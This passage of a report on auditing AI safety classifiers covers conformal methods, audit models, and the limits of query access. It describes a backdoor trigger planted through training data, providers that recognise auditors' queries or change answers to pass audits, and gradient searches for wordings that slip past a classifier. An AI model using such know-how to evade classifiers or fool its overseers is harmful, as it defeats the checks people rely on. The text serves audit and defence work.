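The regression separated the prompts so easily because there were only a few hundred of them and their embeddings had 768 to 4,096 dimensions. When Leong split harmless prompts at random into "old" and "new" for Text-Moderation, 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum, although nothing had changed. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, made the weights informative again. On jailbreak prompts, coverage for Llama Guard rose by 33 points to 88.5%. Coverage for ShieldGemma reached 89.5%,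 which was 20.5 points higher than without weights and 13 points higher than with the faulty weights. At 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both classifiers.

These gains are weak evidence that the method works. All of the old prompts were harmless and all of the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed along with the texts, and importance weighting isn't designed for that. Leong measured the effect of the reduction on coverage only for the jailbreaks. The study also didn't record how often the sets contained both labels, which matters because a system that puts both labels in every set has perfect coverage but sends everything to reviewers.

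Basic conformal sets need only scores and labels, but the weights also need embeddings. An API customer can't see the classifier's embeddings and would have to use a separate embedding model, which carries the same risk of collapse if its embeddings have many dimensions. Leong's experiment doesn't show how well this substitute would work.

Weighted conformal methods can also monitor for changes. Each newly labelled input gets a p-value, roughly the share of old inputs on which the classifier did at least as badly. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a betting test raises an alarm when they aren't. Leong describes a 2025 framework by Prinster and colleagues that keeps reweighting the old inputs to adapt to covariate shift. If the weights account for the new mix of inputs, the p-values stay evenly spread and there is no alarm. An alarm therefore suggests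 either a change that the weights can't account for, such as concept shift, or bad weights. After a collapse like the one Leong found, the deployer couldn't tell which of the two had caused the alarm.

### Learning where the classifier fails

A deployer with a few hundred labels from the new traffic no longer has to guess the kind of shift. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split such a sample in two. They use the first part to train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the existing classifier gets an input right. The audit model can use the input, the classifier's score and any other available signal. They use the second part to calculate the conformal cut-off.

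For a classifier with two labels, the audit model's output replaces the original score. For example, the audit model might learn that "harmless" is often wrong for Portuguese requests about medicines. If the classifier labels such a request "harmless" with 98% confidence, but the audit model gives that label only a 60% chance of being right, the new probability of harm is 40%. Overall coverage stays at the target under any shift because the cut-off comes from the same traffic as the inputs it applies to. A poor audit model makes the sets less useful but does not change overall coverage.

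Zhou and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 200 to 5,000 labels and on images with 200 to 2,000. In one test, a tumour classifier trained at one hospital received 10% of its images from another. Every method reached the target of 90% coverage overall, but standard conformal prediction did so by covering easy images well while falling short on those the classifier often got wrong. The audit model improved coverage on the hard images and kept the prediction sets small on average. Retraining the classifier on the same labels produced larger sets that barely distinguished hard images from easy ones.

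Rare harm would make the audit model much harder to train, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it performs poorly with very little data. Of 1,000 randomly chosen chatbot requests, 500 might go to the audit model. At the running example's error rates, those 500 would contain about ten false alarms and, about 60% of the time, no misses. The audit model could therefore learn to recognize false alarms but not misses.

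Sampling more heavily where misses are likely would give the deployer more to learn from. The labelled requests would then no longer resemble the traffic, so the deployer would have to weight them when calculating the cut-off. It would know these weights because it chose the sampling probabilities.

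## What can queries alone not establish?

An external auditor could not answer every question about a classifier through its API, even with unlimited queries and perfect labels. Some questions are unanswerable in principle because the API would return the same outputs whichever explanation were true. Others could be settled with more queries or labels, but nobody can pay for the number needed. For still others, the provider or a platform has the answer and could choose to share it.

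### Inputs nobody has sent

A random sample with no misses puts an upper limit on the miss rate, but only for traffic like the sample. Users could later start sending a kind of request that the classifier always misses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without additional assumptions.

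Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that the classifier passes any text containing a particular string of 12 letters (a backdoor). There are $26^{12}$ possible strings, about 95 million billion, so an auditor who tried a million every second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. With the weights, the auditor could look for signs of the backdoor inside the model, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do such analysis thoroughly at scale.

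For a short list of inputs, cost is the only limit on what queries can establish. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes audit requirements that cap a system's worst loss over a chosen set of inputs. If the set consists of 20 group names, each inserted into 500 harmless sentence templates, the auditor can send all 10,000 sentences and find out whether the classifier wrongly flags any.

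### Other people's traffic

An auditor cannot learn the prevalence on someone else's platform through queries alone, but could estimate it by sampling the platform's logs if the platform gave permission.

According to Cen and Alur, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires auditors to test a tool for bias on historical data from its actual use, and allows other test data only if there isn't enough. But the law lets employers leave out some periods if they disclose the omission. A similar rule for safety classifiers would work better if the auditor drew the sample, because a platform could otherwise pick its quietest weeks.

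### The cause of a measured bias

Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also flagged African-American English disproportionately often. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues call such disparities "measurable but not explicable". The cause could be who labelled the training data, what instructions they had, or which texts they saw. Each would need a different remedy, but all can produce the same scores. Masking words one at a time can identify the words that raise a score, but not why the model learned to react to them.

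Documents can sometimes help explain a score when queries alone can't. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that Jigsaw's partly published annotation scheme let annotators label a comment toxic for either reason alone. If Perspective gives a high score to a rude comment that would drive nobody away, the scores alone can't show whether the model learned its labels correctly.

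*Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022) shows that queries can reveal some facts about training data. The auditor tests whether a group, such as women, was underrepresented in the training set relative to a reference population. The auditor first trains a "shadow" model on a representative sample, using the same algorithm and number of examples as the developer, and then trains a simple "distinguisher" model to tell the audited model from the shadow model by how well each performs on batches of queries. If the developer's data contained few women, the distinguisher's accuracy will differ between queries about men and queries about women. To see how large a difference chance produces, the auditor repeats the procedure, replacing the audited model with another model trained on a representative sample.

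The table shows how often the method detected underrepresentation when Juarez and colleagues allowed a 10% false alarm rate. The reference population was split evenly between the two groups.

| Larger group's share of training data | Drug dosing | Income prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 82% | 80% |
| 80% | 38% | 41% |
| 70% | 24% | 24% |
| 60% | 12% | 15% |

At a 60:40 mix, the method did hardly better than chance. But it could detect large gaps that comparing accuracies would miss. An income model trained only on men was about as accurate for women as for men (78.7% against 79.0%), and an auditor who compared the two accuracies would have detected the problem only 10% of the time. On one set of face photographs, though, comparing accuracies detected 99% of cases and the method detected 64%.

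An auditor of a commercial safety classifier would struggle to use Juarez and colleagues' method for detecting underrepresentation in training data. The method requires knowing the training algorithm and, at least roughly, the size of the training set, and training a copy of a large language model would be expensive. The auditor would also have to specify what mix of texts the training set should have contained. Juarez and colleagues did not test the method on text classifiers. They note that underrepresentation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap in accuracy, so detecting it doesn't prove that it caused the gap.

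Queries can also provide evidence that particular test items were in the training data, but as with Young's guard models, it is hard to rule out other explanations. The provider could check by searching its data, so the main obstacle is that the auditor lacks permission to do the same.

### Is the audited endpoint the system people use?

A product may add filters before or after the model behind an API, and Casper and colleagues note that an auditor with only queries can't study these parts separately. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared the APIs of two chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with their web interfaces. In one week of October 2025, the researchers sent 100 statements on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects through each interface. Two of the researchers judged together which reply to each statement was more heavily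 moderated, and two language models judged the same pairs. The table shows how many of the 100 statements one interface moderated more than the other.

| Judge | Gemini: API more | Gemini: web more | ChatGPT: API more | ChatGPT: web more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 18 | 13 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 42 | 5 | 78 |

The evidence is too weak to support Lipphardt and colleagues' conclusion that the web interfaces are consistently more restrictive. The researchers' own counts are far too small to show a difference. GPT-4o's counts could be due to chance, since a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time if neither interface were stricter. Only Claude's counts show a clear difference, and Claude agreed with the researchers on just 14% of ChatGPT's replies.

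A separate classifier, which labelled each reply on its own, reversed the result for Gemini. It labelled 89% of the API's replies as moderated, against 78% of the web interface's. For ChatGPT, it labelled 26% of the API's replies and 86% of the web interface's as moderated, which agreed with Claude's result. ChatGPT's web replies were also about twice as long as its API replies, which may have influenced the judges. The study had no harmless statements for comparison, and it measured how chatbots reply rather than how a safety classifier labels text.

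An auditor could test whether a product relies only on the API's flag by sending 500 items through both the API and the product. If the product blocks items that the API doesn't flag, something else also affects the outcome. If all 500 results match, the two could still differ on up to about 0.6% of similar items, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Testing more items would lower that limit, but it would cost more and may require permission, because many products block automated testing.

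### Providers that recognise an auditor

A provider that can identify an auditor's queries can answer them differently from everyone else's. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its searchable Ad Library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scams it found. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite this report in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* and say Meta's actions gave a false impression of compliance.

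Changing a few answers can be enough to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor measures the gap $d$ between two groups in the share of inputs that the classifier flags, and tolerates a gap of $\varepsilon$. If the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ inputs in the test set, Godinot and colleagues show that the provider must change at least

$$m = \lceil (|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min} \rceil$$

answers. With 400 inputs split equally between the groups and a gap 0.01 above the limit, this is two answers.

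Recall is also easy to fake. If a classifier catches 170 of 200 harmful test items, its recall is 85%, and the provider has to change only ten answers to raise it to 90%. The provider would first need to know which items are harmful, but it could have people label a few hundred queries quickly.

To catch this, an auditor can include canaries, which are inputs whose honest answers it already knows, perhaps because it sent them earlier from an ordinary account. If the test set has $n$ inputs and $k$ canaries, the provider changes $m$ answers, and each canary has a probability $q$ of going unrecognised, then

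$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

With 50 unrecognisable canaries among 400 inputs, the auditor has a 22% chance of detecting two changed answers and a 72% chance of detecting ten.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test set inside a much larger one. The provider labels the larger set, and the auditor uses private information retrieval, a form of encrypted lookup, to fetch only the answers it wants without revealing which ones they are. Godinot and colleagues prove that a dishonest provider then has to change many more answers to hide the same gap. The provider still knows that it is labelling inputs for an audit, so the auditor needs canaries to check that the provider used its ordinary model. The regulator must also have the power to impose the procedure.

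*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that an auditor can recognise manipulated answers only if it has some idea of what honest answers would look like. An auditor of a safety classifier could get that idea from past answers in several deployers' logs.

Repeated audits give a company another opportunity to mislead auditors if it knows the dates. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates a company that reports honestly on audit dates and misreports on others. The benchmark doesn't estimate how often real companies do this, but the possibility is a good reason to keep audit dates secret.

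A provider could also answer honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this case using a framework by Yan and Zhang. The new model must give the same answers as the old one to every input the auditor sent, because the auditor could resend those inputs. The auditor knows what family of models the provider uses, such as decision trees, and tries to choose queries so that all models in the family that fit the answers have nearly the same value of whatever the audit measures.

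Yan and Zhang showed that random sampling achieves this with a number of queries on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log|\mathcal H|$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of models in the family and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated difference. Halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the number of queries. Choosing each query in light of the earlier answers can require fewer for some families, but they also proved that the smallest possible number is hard to compute or even approximate.

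The 2024 paper proves that no strategy beats random sampling if the model family can fit any set of labels, because the answer to one input then puts no constraint on the answers to the others. Large neural networks come close to this flexibility. Suppose there are 100,000 possible harmful messages, and an auditor tests 1,000 of them and measures a recall of 90%. If the provider keeps those 1,000 answers but is free to change the rest, the true recall could be anywhere between 0.9% and 99.9%. An anchor set made of those 1,000 messages can't detect the change, because its answers stay the same. Fresh inputs can detect it, so an auditor should send some at every audit.

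These results describe what a provider could do and aren't evidence that any classifier provider has done it. Juarez and colleagues argue that a provider can't reliably recognise their kind of audit, because its queries resemble ordinary use. Tests of safety classifiers are easier to spot, because half the items may be harmful and many come from well-known datasets.

The simplest way to check whether a provider treats auditors differently is to send the same items from a declared auditor's account and an ordinary customer's account. If the answers differ more between the accounts than between repeated queries from one account, the provider is treating the accounts differently. Matching answers are weaker evidence of equal treatment, because the provider may have recognised the items. To rule that out, an auditor needs queries that the provider can't distinguish from ordinary traffic, or its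 own copy of the model.

### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than queries. They recommend access to the weights and to "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Cen and Alur argue that query access is the necessary minimum and also has advantages. With it, auditors test the finished model, whereas the same training data or code could produce many models that behave differently. Query access also exposes fewer trade secrets, costs less, and lets auditors use one test for several providers and keep using it after a provider changes its design.

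The results of such audits are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor gets the same system as everyone else. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behavior, and their own list of limitations includes manipulation by providers.

An auditor with the weights can still run every test that needs only queries, so the advantages of queries aren't an argument against further access. The real objections are secrecy and cost. To reduce the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run approved analyses through a special API, work at the provider's offices, or accept legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. They compare on-site work to the inspection of nuclear facilities, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors.

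The two papers disagree less than their main claims suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or working practices, and they would grant further access when a particular question requires it. Queries give the most direct evidence of recall on a defined set of inputs, and access to the weights would add little. Casper and colleagues have the better case when an auditor needs to know why the classifier fails or what failures the test set missed.

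Cen and Alur also show that the incentive to share information depends on which side has the burden of proof. Suppose a rule requires a recall of at least 90%, and the auditor tests for it at the usual 5% level with only 50 harmful items. If the law presumes that the provider complies, a classifier that catches 42 of them passes, because one with a true recall of 90% would catch 42 or fewer about 12% of the time. If the law presumes that the provider doesn't comply, even a classifier that catches 48 fails, because one with a true recall of 90% would catch 48 or more about 11% of the time. The provider therefore benefits from keeping the sample small under the first presumption, but has a reason to offer more data under the second.

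### What further access adds

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Whether a change in accuracy came from the model or the inputs | Whether users get the same version |
| Random traffic samples | Prevalence, precision and recall on real inputs, after labelling | Why the errors occur |
| Labelled appeals | What kinds of harmless content the classifier flags | Misses, and the overall false positive rate |
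| Training-data descriptions | Possible causes of bias, such as missing languages or unclear instructions | How the finished model behaves |
| Weights | Errors that the auditor can search for directly | Prevalence, and whether the product uses these weights |

Hartmann and colleagues point out that repeating a query repeats the measurement when the classifier's version is pinned. They criticise OpenAI's alias because the version behind it can change, though OpenAI's dated snapshot avoids this problem while it remains available.

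A traffic sample gives an external auditor most of what a deployer has. Appeals are less representative because users decide whether to appeal. If users of one language appeal twice as often as others, their false alarms will look twice as common as they are. The auditor can still use appeals to find types of error worth testing, such as false alarms on counter-speech or reclaimed slurs.

A list of the languages in the training data could explain low recall in Portuguese, but only the annotators' instructions would show whether the annotators treated insults as hate speech.

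The weights let an auditor calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the model's input would change the score. The auditor can use them to search for wordings that get past the classifier instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues note that this search is harder for text than for images, because words can't change by tiny amounts, but several methods work around the problem. An auditor with its own copy of the model can also run any number of tests without the provider seeing them. The auditor must check that the copy matches the deployed model, for example by comparing its scores with the API's on fresh inputs.

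Some providers have begun to give outsiders internal access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff.

### What laws and contracts allow

The EU's Digital Services Act is the law most relevant to safety classifiers among those Cen and Alur reviewed in 2024. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year and gives researchers special access to data and systems. The Act remains among the laws that platforms face in 2026, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Because these duties apply to platforms and search engines, a regulator would probably have to go through the platforms that use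 a classifier to reach a company that only sells one.

Even with a legal right to access, auditors may still not get the data they need. Godinot and colleagues describe cases in which companies provided data late, with errors or not at all. The Digital Services Act requires auditors to protect confidential information, and California's privacy law doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments. New York City's law gives auditors historical data, but only for hiring tools.

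An auditor without a legal right of access depends on the provider's terms. Such terms kept commercial APIs out of Young's study. Jigsaw required researchers to apply for access to Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues describe the acceptance criteria as opaque. Technical barriers can also limit an audit. Lipphardt and colleagues couldn't automate their browser tests, so they entered every prompt by hand, which helps explain why they used only 100 statements. They also wanted to use Gemini as a third judge, but its API returned a safety block for every request to judge moderation.

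Rate limits can make the results less reliable. At one query a second, the five million queries in the largest audit of commercial services would take 58 days. If the provider updated the model halfway through, the auditor would have measured two different classifiers. The auditor should therefore resend its anchor set throughout a long audit.
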